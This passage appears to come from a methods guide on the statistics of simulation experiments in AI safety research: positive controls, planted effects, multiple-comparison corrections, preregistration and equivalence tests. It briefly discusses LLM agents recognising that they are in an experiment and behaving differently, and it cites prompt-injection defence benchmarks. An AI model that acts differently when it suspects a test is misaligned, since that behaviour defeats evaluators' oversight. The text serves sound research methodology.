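The experimenter can also keep adding runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough, whatever the estimate is. This rule suits simulations whose scatter is unknown in advance. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, planned for precision as well as power when they measured how much the scores of reasoning systems vary between runs. Their power analysis showed that they needed at least nine runs of each configuration, but they made 30, by which point the median 95% interval was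 less than two percentage points wide. In the invented market, the experimenter could add one run to every cell at a time until the standard error of a main effect is about 1.07 points, which gives 80% power for a 3-point effect. The experimenter could also set a maximum number of runs in case the scatter is much larger than expected.

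## Checking that the simulation can show an effect

Running a simulation enough times makes an estimate precise, but a precise estimate of zero is uninformative if the intervention could not have affected the outcome. This happened in SWARM, Aiersilan and Savitt's simulated economy, where toxicity was the same at all six prices for harm. The published figures suggest that toxicity did not change with price in any of the five seeds. If so, all the paired differences are exactly zero and the confidence interval has zero width. The result still provides no evidence about whether charging for harm would make agents safer.

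### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators call the property missing here assay sensitivity, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The term appears in *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), an ICH guideline for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. The FDA issued the guideline as its own guidance in 2001.

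A trial that finds a difference was able to detect one. When a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not detect its effect, and the result alone does not show which. Even established treatments for depression, anxiety and angina do not reliably beat placebo in trials. The guidance also notes that careless work usually obscures differences, so researchers who hope to find an effect have a stronger reason to be careful than those who hope to find none. A platform that would rather not pay for audits has little reason to improve a simulation in which audits show no effect.

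Most of the causes on the FDA's list have counterparts in a simulation. A mechanism may never fire, just as patients may not take the drug. Scripted agents may ignore fines, just as patients may not respond to the drug. A second safeguard may already stop the same harm, just as another medicine may already have the same effect as the drug. Finally, the market may have hardly any harm to prevent, just as patients may recover without treatment.

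The FDA accepts two kinds of evidence for assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to detect a real effect. One is a record of similar trials that reliably detected a known treatment, which simulated agent markets do not yet have. The other is a third arm, in which some patients get a drug known to work. If that drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial was capable of showing an effect and the new drug is probably ineffective. A study meant to show that a drug does not cause some side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it.

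### What moved toxicity in SWARM

SWARM estimates the probability p that an interaction is beneficial. It then calculates

toxicity = average of (1 − p) over accepted interactions

payoff = share of surplus − transfer − governance costs − ρ × expected harm + reputation bonus

where ρ is the share of the expected harm that an agent has to pay for. The scripts generate the inputs to p, such as progress on the task, according to each agent's type. Since ρ appears only in the payoff, which these agents ignore, it cannot change toxicity. The welfare figures confirm this. At all six prices they fit the line 262.14 − 329.65ρ to within 0.01, as they would if the same interactions took place every time and only the bill changed.

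Four other levers were tested in a stricter scenario, so readers can use the table to compare results within a lever, but not to compare the price of harm with the other levers.

| Lever in SWARM | Setting | Toxicity (± standard deviation) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of harm (ρ) | 0 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | 262 |
| | 1 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | −68 |
| Transaction tax | 0% | 0.2936 ± 0.0018 | 136 |
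| | 30% | 0.3131 ± 0.0089 | 72 |
| Pause threshold | 0.20 | 0.3347 ± 0.0092 | 38 |
| | 0.35 | 0.2996 ± 0.0105 | 109 |
| | 0.50 | 0.3327 ± 0.0058 | 144 |
| | 0.65 | 0.3265 ± 0.0083 | 147 |
| | 0.80 | 0.3265 ± 0.0083 | 147 |
| Share of interactions audited | 0% | 0.2985 ± 0.0097 | 112 |
| | 50% | 0.2998 ± 0.0108 | 107 |

Raising the tax from 0 to 30% increased toxicity by 0.0195. Aiersilan and Savitt divide by 5 instead of 4 when they calculate a variance, so the standard error of each average is half the published standard deviation, and the standard error of the difference is

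√(0.0018² + 0.0089²)/2 ≈ 0.0045.

The increase is therefore 4.3 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 0.007 to 0.032, and toxicity also rose at each step in between. This calculation does not account for both settings using the same seeds, because the published table does not give results for each seed. Aiersilan and Savitt call the increase marginal and elsewhere describe toxicity as largely invariant to the tax. The increase is small, about 7% of the starting level, but it is probably real and goes in the wrong direction for a safety measure. The tax also reduced activity, so it may have raised harm per interaction without raising total harm.

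This result is odd because the published equations subtract the tax from payoffs in the same way as the price of harm. The tax presumably acts through a part of the program that the equations leave out, such as the rules for accepting an interaction. A log of what changed first when the tax went up would confirm or rule this out.

The pause rule freezes an agent whose running toxicity exceeds a threshold. The rows for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 are identical in both averages and both standard deviations, which suggests that the rule never acted differently under the two settings. It may never have fired, or it may have frozen the same agents both times, which is possible because Aiersilan and Savitt put the expected toxicity of an adversarial agent at about 0.9, above both thresholds. Either way, the two rows amount to a single experiment, so their agreement is not evidence that the choice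 of threshold is unimportant.

The headline claim is that strict governance reduced welfare by 40% from the baseline, from 181 to 109, without lowering toxicity. But the two scenarios also differ in their agents and payoffs. Under strict governance, a beneficial interaction is worth 2.5 instead of 2.0, a harmful one loses 1.5 instead of 1.0, and the harm to others counts as 3.0 instead of 2.0. Testing the claim requires a run of the strict scenario's seven agents, with the same payoffs but no governance, and the published tables don't include one. They do support the narrower claim that, within the strict scenario, removing only the 10% tax raised welfare from 109 to 136 without raising toxicity.

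Aiersilan and Savitt explain much of this themselves. They state that the price affects payoffs but not the quality of interactions, and they attribute the collapse in welfare to agents that cannot adapt. Their limitations section lists these static agents, along with an uncalibrated formula for p, simplified acceptance rules and a fixed set of agent types. But the abstract reports the unchanged toxicity without the explanation, so someone who reads only the abstract could take it for a finding about pricing.

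In their follow-up, where agents adapt which interactions they accept, toxicity fell 34% and welfare rose 137%, with harm at full price throughout. Toxicity can therefore fall in a model of this kind, but the comparison measures the effect of adaptation. Finding the effect of the price would require comparing adaptive agents with and without it.

### Did the mechanism act, and could it have mattered?

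The easiest check is to log whether each step of the mechanism happened. In the invented market, audits are supposed to reduce harm in several steps. An auditor inspects a task and finds a fraud, the agent pays a fine, agents cheat less, and fewer tasks end in harm. The experimenter should count the events at each step. Suppose that in a typical run auditors inspect 25 tasks, find 5 frauds and impose 5 fines, but agents cheat as often as before. Then the audits worked as designed, but the agents did not respond to them. If the log shows no inspections at all, the fault is in the program.

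With scripted agents and a shared seed, the experimenter can also compare the complete logs of a run with audits and a run without them. The first difference outside the accounts shows when the audits first mattered, and if there is none, they never did. SWARM already logs every interaction, so this check would take minutes. With LLM agents, the logs differ even if the audits have no effect, so only the counts are useful.

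A log also shows which runs never took place. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the server rejected every request because the program had sent its instructions in a format that the models' templates do not accept. These runs had a defence switched on, so they looked like perfect protection. After Bounite and Iklassov corrected the format, attacks on one of the two models, Gemma-3-27B, succeeded slightly more often with the defence than without it.

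The next check is to test an extreme dose. In the invented market, the experimenter would audit every task and make the fines ruinous. A handful of runs is enough to show whether harm stays at 20%, and if it does, a realistic audit rate cannot be expected to lower it. Aiersilan and Savitt's highest price for harm was an extreme dose of this kind. The experimenter should also include at least one intermediate dose, because testing only the extremes can hide an effect that is largest in the middle. Toxicity differed by only 0.008, or about 1.3 standard errors, between pause thresholds of 0.20 and 0.80, but at 0.35 it was about 0.03 lower than at either end.

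### Positive controls

A positive control is a change that should have an effect, like a drug already known to work. In the invented market, the experimenter could replace half of the dishonest agents with honest ones, which should lower harm from 20% to about 10%. Comparing eight runs of this control with the 16 runs that have no mechanism gives about 96% power to detect such a drop. If harm does not fall, the experimenter should fix the simulation before testing anything else.

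The control should also affect the outcome by the same route as the mechanism being tested. SWARM contains an accidental control for its audits. Raising the pause threshold from 0.35 to 0.50 in the same scenario increased toxicity by 0.033, or 5.5 standard errors. Toxicity can therefore change in this scenario, and five seeds were enough to detect it, so a fixed outcome does not explain why audits had almost no effect. But pausing removes agents from the market, while an audit only costs them money, so the control does not show that even a large penalty would change these agents' behavior.

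Replacing dishonest agents in the invented market has the same weakness. It shows that harm can fall and that the scoring registers the fall, but it doesn't test whether agents cheat less when cheating is less profitable, which is how audits are supposed to work. A second control could double the profit from cheating. If harm does not rise, the agents are probably not weighing profits, so fines will not deter them.

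Bounite and Iklassov dropped four models, including Granite-4.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, because none of them ever called a tool in the format that the benchmark requires. These models would have looked perfectly secure even without a defence, so every defence would have looked useless.

### Identical arms and planted effects

A positive control tests whether the agents and the scoring can respond, but not whether the statistical analysis is sound. A very large effect in the control is also weak evidence that the experiment could detect a 3-point reduction.

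To count false alarms, the experimenter compares two groups of runs with identical settings and labels one of them as if it had the mechanism. With scripted agents and shared seeds, any difference between the groups is a bug. With independent runs, about 5% of such comparisons should be significant at the 0.05 level. A much higher rate means the analysis underestimates the noise, for instance because it counts tasks instead of runs, or something else differs between the groups, such as the day they ran.

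Bounite and Iklassov compared undefended agents with themselves in 52 pairs of runs that differed only in the hash seed. They used McNemar's test, which checks whether more of the changed verdicts went in one direction than chance would explain. Three pairs differed significantly, close to the 2.6 expected from a sound test. They point out that this neither shows nor excludes a problem, because the pairs share runs. A second check did find a problem, because the variance of the attack success rate between runs was 1.7 times what it would be if cases varied independently, as the test assumes. Simulated data with independent cases produced a ratio that high only 1.6% of the time.

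Estimating the false alarm rate takes many comparisons. A thousand comparisons between identical conditions, which take little compute with scripted agents, estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. With a few dozen runs of LLM agents, it is more informative to compare the observed scatter between runs with the scatter that the analysis assumes.

To test for the opposite error, the experimenter plants an effect of known size and counts how often the analysis finds it. Bounite and Iklassov started with twelve runs of Llama-3.1-8B without a defence, each with its own random tool order. They randomly assigned six runs to each arm, then made a random set of attacks fail in every run of one arm, as a real defence might. They repeated this 2,000 times for each effect size. The table gives the share of repetitions in which each of three analyses reported an effect.

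| Planted reduction in attack success | Six runs per arm, averaged | One run per arm, McNemar's test | Six runs per arm, worst-case test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 point | 21.2% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| 10 points | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

Averaged runs detected a 3-point effect in every repetition, compared with 29.5% for single runs, but the averaged comparison used six times as many runs. With four runs per arm instead of six, it detected the effect 65% of the time. The worst-case test counts a defence as effective only if its effect is larger than any the tool order could have produced. On this agent, the test never detected even a 10-point reduction, so a negative result is very weak evidence that a defence has no effect. On Qwen3.5-9B, whose verdicts depend much less on the tool order, the same test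 detected a 5-point reduction 99.2% of the time.

Bounite and Iklassov caution that these rates only illustrate statistical power, because every repetition reshuffles the same twelve runs. The planted effect is also more consistent than a real one, since the same attacks fail in every run. They planted it in the verdicts after the agents had acted, so it tests the analysis but not the agents.

An experimenter can test more steps by planting the effect earlier. In the invented market, editing the transcripts so that 3 of every 100 tasks change from harmful to harmless also tests the model that labels the tasks. If that model overlooks a third of harmful tasks, the planted reduction of 3 points will appear as 2. With 64 runs per arm, the analysis should detect a planted effect of 3 points about 80% of the time, so a single miss doesn't mean something is wrong.

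### Agents that recognise the experiment

An LLM agent may react to being in an experiment. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited 42 studies of simulated LLM societies and could evaluate 34 of them. They showed five language models the instructions from those 34 studies and asked what each simulation was meant to study. The models answered correctly in 47.6% of cases.

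A simulation's outcome can change when the agents recognize the theory being tested. Zhou and colleagues repeated a study of balance theory, a social psychology theory that friendships and enmities among three people settle into stable patterns, such as the enemy of an enemy becoming a friend. When the prompt stated who was whose friend, 60.7% of the groups ended in a balanced state, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, 34.4% did. The second version differed from the first in several ways at once, but in separate tests, hiding the study's purpose reduced balance the most, varying the agents' profiles reduced it less, and adding conversation alone had a negligible effect.

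If agents in a safety experiment recognize that they are being tested, the measured effect could be too small or too large. Agents that suspect a test of honesty may behave well with or without the mechanism, which leaves it no harm to prevent. The mechanism may also reveal the test. For example, agents may infer from a warning about fraud what the researchers are looking for, and the simulation then shows an effect that would not occur in ordinary use.

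The agents' instructions can also build in the result a study is meant to test. In one study of fake news, agents were told to show confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs. When Zhou and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. In the invented market, a prompt that tells agents to respect the auditors would have a similar effect, and a reduction in cheating would mostly measure how well the agents obey the prompt.

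The 47.6% should be interpreted carefully, because a model that can name a study's purpose when asked may not think about it while playing a merchant. Zhou and colleagues limit their principles to simulations that make claims about human societies. Agents in a study of AI need not behave like humans, but they should still act as they would outside a test. For the invented market, the experimenter could show the model each arm's prompts in separate calls and ask what the study is about. If the model often guesses correctly, or does so more often in one arm, the experimenter can do a few runs with reworded prompts and a less familiar setting to see whether harm changes.

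### Matching a human result

Researchers sometimes validate a simulation by checking that an intervention has the same effect on simulated people as on real ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, showed in November that a simulation which never responds can pass this check. The usual criterion is an equivalence test, which declares a match if the 90% interval for the difference between the two effects lies within a margin of ±δ. A simulation that always gives an effect of exactly zero differs from the human estimate b by b itself, so it passes whenever

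|b| + 1.645 × (standard error of b) < δ.

Suppose a real platform resembling the invented market found that audits prevented 1 harmful task per 100, with a standard error of 1 point, and the experimenter accepts any simulation within 3 points. For a simulation in which the audits are not connected, the left side is about 2.6, which is below 3, so the simulation would pass.

Shao and colleagues applied this formula to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed 58, but a fixed prediction of zero would have passed 42 of those. Predictions as noisy as GPT-4's with no true effect would have passed about 61 on average. The 16 comparisons that GPT-4 passed and the fixed zero failed are better evidence for GPT-4, since noise alone would have produced fewer than two.

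The remedy is a positive control on the simulated people's own responses. Shao and colleagues simulated an experiment that told Americans how many other Americans support action against global warming. The message changed people's intentions to speak up by only 0.007 standard deviations, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched this within the margin of 0.1. Two other models also matched it, although their effects had the wrong sign, and a simulation that always returned zero would have matched it too. The control therefore used beliefs and tested whether those who had underestimated public support the most revised their estimates the most, as people should. Sonnet passed, with a pattern close to the human one. But its average change in belief was 0.065 standard deviations, against 0.351 in people, so a control that tests only the direction of a response can miss a response that is far too weak.

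In a second study, on group discussions, the simulation could not have shown an effect as large as the one in humans. A facilitator had helped human groups bring up 2.9 more of 30 relevant facts. Sonnet's groups already brought up 27.24 without a facilitator, so even a perfect one could have added only 2.76.

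## Handling many comparisons

A factorial experiment on audits, suspension and the reputation record tests seven effects, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. If none of the effects exists and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%.

Seven comparisons, each tested at the 5% level, give about a 30% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and there are no real differences. Measuring four outcomes, such as harm, completed tasks, refusals and survival, raises the number of tests to 28 and the chance to 1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76%. Outcomes from the same runs are usually correlated, so the true chance tends to lie between 30% and 76%.

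Few researchers correct for testing several effects at once. In *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA*, Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015) checked all 819 articles that six leading psychology journals published in 2010. Almost half used analysis of variance with several factors, which tests the same effects as the regression for a factorial experiment. Only four of those articles, about 1%, made any correction, which was to first run an overall test of whether any effect exists. This gives little protection once one effect is real, because the overall test then tends to pass whether or not the other effects exist.

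### Three corrections applied to seven p-values

Suppose the factorial in the invented market gives the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. The other columns show each method's threshold for each p-value.

| Effect | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| B | 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| A–B interaction | 0.024 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
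| C | 0.027 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| A–C interaction | 0.041 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| B–C interaction | 0.30 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| A–B–C interaction | 0.62 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the result, 0.0071, to all of them. Only audits (A) pass.

In Holm's method, the experimenter compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the second smallest with 0.05/6, the third with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The experimenter treats that effect and all the remaining ones as non-significant. Here, the effects of audits and suspension are significant, and the procedure stops at the A–B interaction.

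The Benjamini–Hochberg method sets a threshold for each p-value by multiplying 0.05 by the p-value's rank and dividing by the number of tests. The experimenter starts with the largest p-value and moves up the table until one is at or below its threshold. That effect and every effect above it are significant. Here the first to qualify is the reputation record, whose p-value of 0.027 is below its threshold of 0.0286. The A–B interaction is above it in the table, so it also counts as significant, although it misses its own threshold.

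The three methods thus yield one, two and four significant effects, compared with five without correction. They differ because they control different error rates. Bonferroni and Holm keep the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false positive in the whole family of tests, at 5% or less, however the tests are correlated and whichever effects are real. Holm's method detects every effect that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so it is the better choice for testing. Bonferroni makes it easier to report matching confidence intervals, which for seven tests are 99.3% intervals. The European Union's drug regulator warns in *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) that such intervals do not exist for many of the more complex procedures.

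When tests are independent or positively correlated, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With the limit set at 5%, an experimenter with 20 significant results should expect at most about one to be a false positive. Cramer and colleagues recommend this kind of control for picking candidates from a large set when a stricter experiment will follow.

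### Is correction worth its price?

Correction makes real effects harder to detect. Lakens (2016), in *Error Control in Exploratory ANOVA's*, simulated experiments with three two-level factors in which four of the seven effects were real. Holm's method cut the power to detect them from 87% to 68%. In the invented market, correcting for seven tests by Bonferroni raises the first term in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 2.69. The number of runs must then grow by a factor of

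(2.69 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.6,

from 126 to about 200. With only 128 runs, the power to detect a 3-point effect falls from 80% to about 55%. The price rises slowly with the number of tests. Three tests take a third more runs than one, and 28 tests take twice as many.

A deeper objection is that the choice of family, the set of comparisons corrected together, is arbitrary. A commenter on Lakens's post imagines two researchers with the same data, one interested in three comparisons and the other in those three plus seven more. Their corrected p-values for the shared comparisons differ, although the evidence is identical. The commenter had reviewed a manuscript that presented conditions run together as two experiments, so that each needed less correction. It is also hard to see why one team testing three mechanisms in a factorial should face a stricter threshold than three teams testing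 one each.

The best reply is EMEA's principle that multiple tests inflate false claims only when someone can choose the most favourable result. If the operators decide on each mechanism separately and the report gives all three results equal prominence, there is a good case for testing each at 0.05. If the headline will be whichever mechanism worked, the error rate that matters is the chance that at least one useless mechanism appears to work. Readers tend to pick out the positive result even when the report doesn't emphasise it, so correcting for a small main family of tests is a sensible default. Lakens accepts that the correction depends on the researcher's intentions, but researchers can write those down in advance. Naming only the tests of real interest also recovers some of the power lost to correction.

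### Defining families before the data arrive

Zhao and Lin (2026) planned for multiple comparisons in *DEPUTYBENCH*, a benchmark of whether AI office agents check that a request is permitted before acting on it. One experiment, across 29 tasks, varied whether the request reminded the agent to check and whether the fact that settled permission took one lookup or had to be pieced together from several records. Zhao and Lin froze the plan and the analysis code before seeing results. They named three primary contrasts, all for safety: the effect of the reminder with each kind of evidence, and the interaction between the two factors. They used Holm's method for these and Benjamini–Hochberg for 60 secondary contrasts. If none of those 60 effects existed, testing each at the 5% level without correction would produce three false positives on average.

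In 2,784 runs with six models, the reminder raised safety by 0.3 percentage points when one lookup was enough and by 2.3 points when the agent had to combine records. The p-values for the three primary contrasts, adjusted for multiple comparisons, were 0.84, 0.37 and 0.37, all above the 0.05 threshold.

A separate experiment tested five changes to the prompt on three outcomes. Zhao and Lin treated these 15 comparisons as their own family, with a false discovery rate of 10%, and five were significant. One was for a control condition that only added irrelevant facts to the prompt. It appeared to raise task completion by 5.2 points, but against a larger baseline the gain shrank to 3.5 points, with an interval that included zero. The original result may well be a false discovery. This is a normal risk with this method, so its findings are better treated as candidates for further testing.

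For the invented market, the primary family could be the three main effects on harm per 100 tasks offered, tested with Holm's method. The four interactions for harm and the 21 effects on the other three outcomes would form a secondary family of 25 tests, tested with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Detecting a 3-point main effect would then take about 168 runs at Holm's strictest step, instead of 200.

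Testing hypotheses in a fixed order avoids the extra runs. The experimenter ranks the hypotheses by importance, tests each at 0.05, and stops at the first result that is not significant. EMEA requires no adjustment for multiple comparisons with this method, but it allows no confirmatory claim about the hypothesis that failed or any ranked after it. For example, if audits are tested first and the result is not significant, the experimenter cannot make a confirmatory claim about suspension, even with a p-value of 0.001. The method therefore suits hypotheses with a natural order, such as a main outcome followed by less important ones.

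### When nothing survives correction

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false positives but misses more real effects. That caution is reasonable when the claim is that a safeguard works. When the tests look for dangers, however, a stricter correction misses more of them and makes the system look safer.

In their companion experiment, for example, Aiersilan and Savitt took 19 non-significant comparisons of Claude models under adversarial prompts as evidence of robust alignment. With Holm's correction, no comparison could be significant unless the smallest p-value was below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. Even if every comparison used all 54 episodes, 27 per group, a shift of half a standard deviation (3 points in the invented market) would pass that threshold only about 10% of the time, compared with 44% without correction. For 80% power, the prompts would have had to shift behavior by about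 1.1 standard deviations. Adding comparisons would have made "robustness" even easier to find, since the threshold for 100 comparisons would be 0.0005.

Aiersilan and Savitt also describe a "safety-trained paradox", in which agents with explicit safety prompts scored slightly higher on toxicity. If that difference was among the 19, it also failed correction, and it would be inconsistent to treat it as a finding while treating the other failures as evidence of no difference.

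Drug regulators handle warnings differently from claims of benefit. According to EMEA, correction is counterproductive when researchers use many tests as a "flagging device" for possible risks, and a substantial difference in adverse effects is a concern whatever its p-value. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (Benda, 2017), a set of slides on the successor guideline, repeats the point and adds that failing to prove an effect does not prove there is none. AI safety researchers should likewise correct the tests behind a claim that a mechanism reduces harm, but not the tests that search for signs of harm. If no effects exist, nineteen uncorrected tests produce about one false alarm, which the experimenter can check by repeating that comparison on new seeds. Researchers who want to claim robustness need equivalence tests.

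### Tests that cannot reach significance

With very few runs, some tests cannot reach significance after correction, however large the effect is. De Curtò and de Zarzà compared three ways of screening influence messages on five metrics, with five seeds per group, for a total of 15 comparisons. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the ten runs and measures how well the ranks separate the two groups. On four metrics, every run with the full set of rules scored better than every run without rules. With five runs per group, complete separation gives the smallest possible two-sided p-value, 2/252 or 0.0079. Multiplying by 15 for the Bonferroni correction gives 0.12.

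The table shows how quickly this limit falls as runs are added.

| Runs per arm | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most tests for which Bonferroni still allows a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 85 |

With one more seed per group, complete separation would have remained significant after correction. De Curtò and de Zarzà instead explain that the correction is conservative with five seeds and rely on Cohen's d. They could also have named a single primary comparison in advance, and its p-value of 0.0079 would have needed no correction. A t-test's p-value has no minimum set by the number of seeds. The d of 4.9 for their composite score implies a t-test p-value below 0.001 even after correction, but five runs are too few to check the test's assumption of normality.

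The study concludes that strict rules alone are insufficient and that a second, softer stage of screening is needed. The comparison behind this conclusion is the study's weakest, and it is not significant even before correction. The composite score was 0.737 with both stages and 0.726 with strict rules alone (uncorrected p = 0.22). If the true effect is as large as the observed one (d = 1.0), an experiment would need about 17 seeds per group to detect it with 80% power.

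Resampling methods put a different lower limit on p-values. In another experiment, Zhao and Lin calculated p-values from 10,000 bootstrap samples and set the minimum at 1/10,000. After Holm's correction for six models, all 12 tests had a p-value of exactly 0.0006, which reflects the number of samples and not the size of the effects. With 100 samples, the corrected minimum would have been 0.06, and no test could have reached significance. Drawing more bootstrap samples solves this without rerunning the agents.

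### Claims that need every test to pass

Suppose the operators of the invented market want to claim that the suspension rule leaves all four outcomes unchanged, within a stated margin for each. Each outcome needs an equivalence test, and all four must pass. If suspension changes one outcome by more than its margin, the operators will wrongly make the claim only if that outcome's test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. No correction is needed, because the experimenter cannot pick the most favourable result.

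Requiring all four tests to pass raises the risk of false negatives, as EMEA points out. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, all four pass only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. In the worst case, the failures never overlap, so the four 20% risks add up to 80% and all four tests pass only 20% of the time. For the whole claim to have 80% power, each test needs about 95%.

A claim that suspension leaves at least one of the outcomes unchanged needs correction for multiple comparisons, because any of the four tests could support it. Claims about every result and claims about at least one both arise in Zhao and Lin's test of whether irrelevant changes to company records, such as different names, affect agents. Averaged over six models, the rate of handling both a forbidden request and its permitted twin correctly fell by 1.0 point, with a 90% interval from −3.3 to +1.3, well inside the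 5-point margin. When each model was tested separately, only Gemini 4 met the margin. The data therefore support equivalence on average but not for every model. Anyone who singled out Gemini 4 as unaffected would have to correct for choosing it from six models.

The same logic applies to combinations of safeguards. To claim that audits and suspension together reduce harm more than either alone, the experimenter must show that the pair beats audits alone and beats suspension alone. EMEA accepts both comparisons at the ordinary significance threshold for a two-ingredient drug.

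### Choices that no formula counts

All these methods require the experimenter to know how many tests were run. But someone who tries four outcomes, three ways of treating failed runs and two mixes of agents has 24 possible analyses, even if they report only one. If the mechanism does nothing, the chance that at least one of the 24 is significant at the 5% level is between 5% and 71%, depending on how strongly the results are correlated.

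Picking the best of several configurations is a common form of multiple comparison. Suppose an experimenter in the invented market tries ten versions of the audit rule, with five runs each, and all ten are equally good. On average, the top-scoring version will look about 4 points better than the typical version through luck alone, which is more than the smallest effect that matters.

The scoring rule can matter even more. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the safety of six models used directly and inside agent programs, with 60,112 scored responses. Recognising refusals with a keyword list instead of an LLM judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

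Exclusions can also change whether a result appears significant. Zhao and Lin found faults in some tasks after running their experiment on reminders. Without those tasks, the effect of the reminder when agents had to combine records rose from 2.3 to 3.0 points, and its interval, 0.6 to 5.7, no longer included zero. Even then, the corrected p-value was 0.08. They report the new figure but keep the one from the planned analysis as their result, because they chose the exclusion after seeing the data.

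*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022), which is about simulations that compare statistical methods, argues that such choices can make any method look superior and are just as harmful when researchers make them unintentionally.

### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by publishing a time-stamped plan before they collect the data. For a simulation, the plan should include the analysis code and name the main outcome, the families of tests and their corrections, the seeds, the number of runs, the stopping rule and the treatment of failed runs. Gringras calls preregistration virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

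Researchers can still depart from a registered plan, and readers can judge the departure by comparing the study with the plan. Gringras registered a set of questions meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then realised that they tested factual recall. An addendum to the plan introduced a proper sycophancy benchmark and kept the original questions as a control. Zhao and Lin disclosed that they ran two rounds of their reminder experiment, although their rule called for one.

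*Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020) argues that readers do not need a preregistered plan if researchers explain their choices, share their data and code, and show that the conclusion holds under other analyses. This argument is strong when applied to scripted simulations, which anyone can rerun with new seeds, but weaker when applied to simulations with LLM agents. Few readers will pay $50 or more per run to check a result, and shared data do not reveal configurations that the researchers tried and left out.

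Preregistration is easier to abuse in simulations than in studies of people, because an experimenter can run the whole study privately and then register the plan that worked. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* recommends registered protocols but states that they will probably help simulation studies less than research on people or animals.

### Confirming a result on new seeds

Testing a single claim once on seeds held out from exploration closes much of this gap. The experimenter can prove that the seeds are new by committing in the plan to derive them from a future public number, such as the result of a lottery draw. A private trial run then gives no advantage, because the effect has to appear again on the new seeds.

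In the invented market, the experimenter could choose the best of the ten audit rules on the exploratory seeds, then make 63 new runs with it and 63 without any mechanism. Comparing these two sets of runs is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and the luck that helped the rule win does not inflate the new estimate. A two-stage approach can also use a looser significance threshold while exploring. Lakens points out that if both stages use a threshold of 0.2, then when there is no effect, both tests will be significant only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

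The code that scores the runs needs a held-out set too. Zhao and Lin revised their scoring program using 257 test cases and held out another 284 until it was final. The program scored 256 of the 257 correctly, but only 266 of the 284, or 94%.

### Specification curves

Some choices have several reasonable answers, and a plan that fixes one of them does not show whether the others would have changed the result. Researchers can check this with a specification curve, which plots the estimates from every defensible combination of choices in order of size. Gringras listed 29 such choices. With only two options each, they would give more than 500 million combinations, so the main curve varied three choices: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat unreadable answers. The main curve had 18 analyses, and a broader, exploratory curve that varied nine choices had 384.

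For the invented market, the experimenter might try three ways of handling failed runs, two ways of handling unreadable replies and two statistical models, which gives 12 analyses when every combination is run. If audits reduce harm by 2.5 to 3.5 points in all 12, these choices hardly matter. If the reduction appears only when the analysis drops failed runs, the experimenter should find out why runs fail more often in one arm than in the other.

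A curve should include only analyses that estimate the same quantity. Harm per accepted task and harm per task offered measure different things, so disagreement between them does not make either result fragile. Every analysis on the curve uses the same runs, so agreement among them is not replication. If the agents in the audit arm happened to be unusually honest in those runs, all 12 estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

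## Reading null and small effects

A significance test checks whether the data rule out an effect of exactly zero. To claim that audits make no difference large enough to matter, the experimenter needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect of 3 points or more, the threshold set before the first run.

### The equivalence test

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. Suppose that in the 128-run factorial experiment on the invented market, the estimated effect of audits on harm is −0.5 points, with a standard error of 1.06.

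1. The first test asks whether audits could really lower harm by 3 points or more. The estimate lies 2.5 points above −3, or 2.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.
2. The second asks whether they could raise harm by 3 points or more. The estimate lies 3.5 points below +3, or 3.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value below 0.001.
3. If both p-values are below 0.05, the effect is equivalent to zero within the margin. The report gives the larger p-value, here 0.01.

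A 90% interval leads to the same conclusion. With 128 runs, it extends 1.66 standard errors, or 1.76 points, to each side of the estimate, so it runs from −2.3 to 1.3 and lies inside the margin. Patra and Jha explain that the interval should be 90%, not 95%, because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

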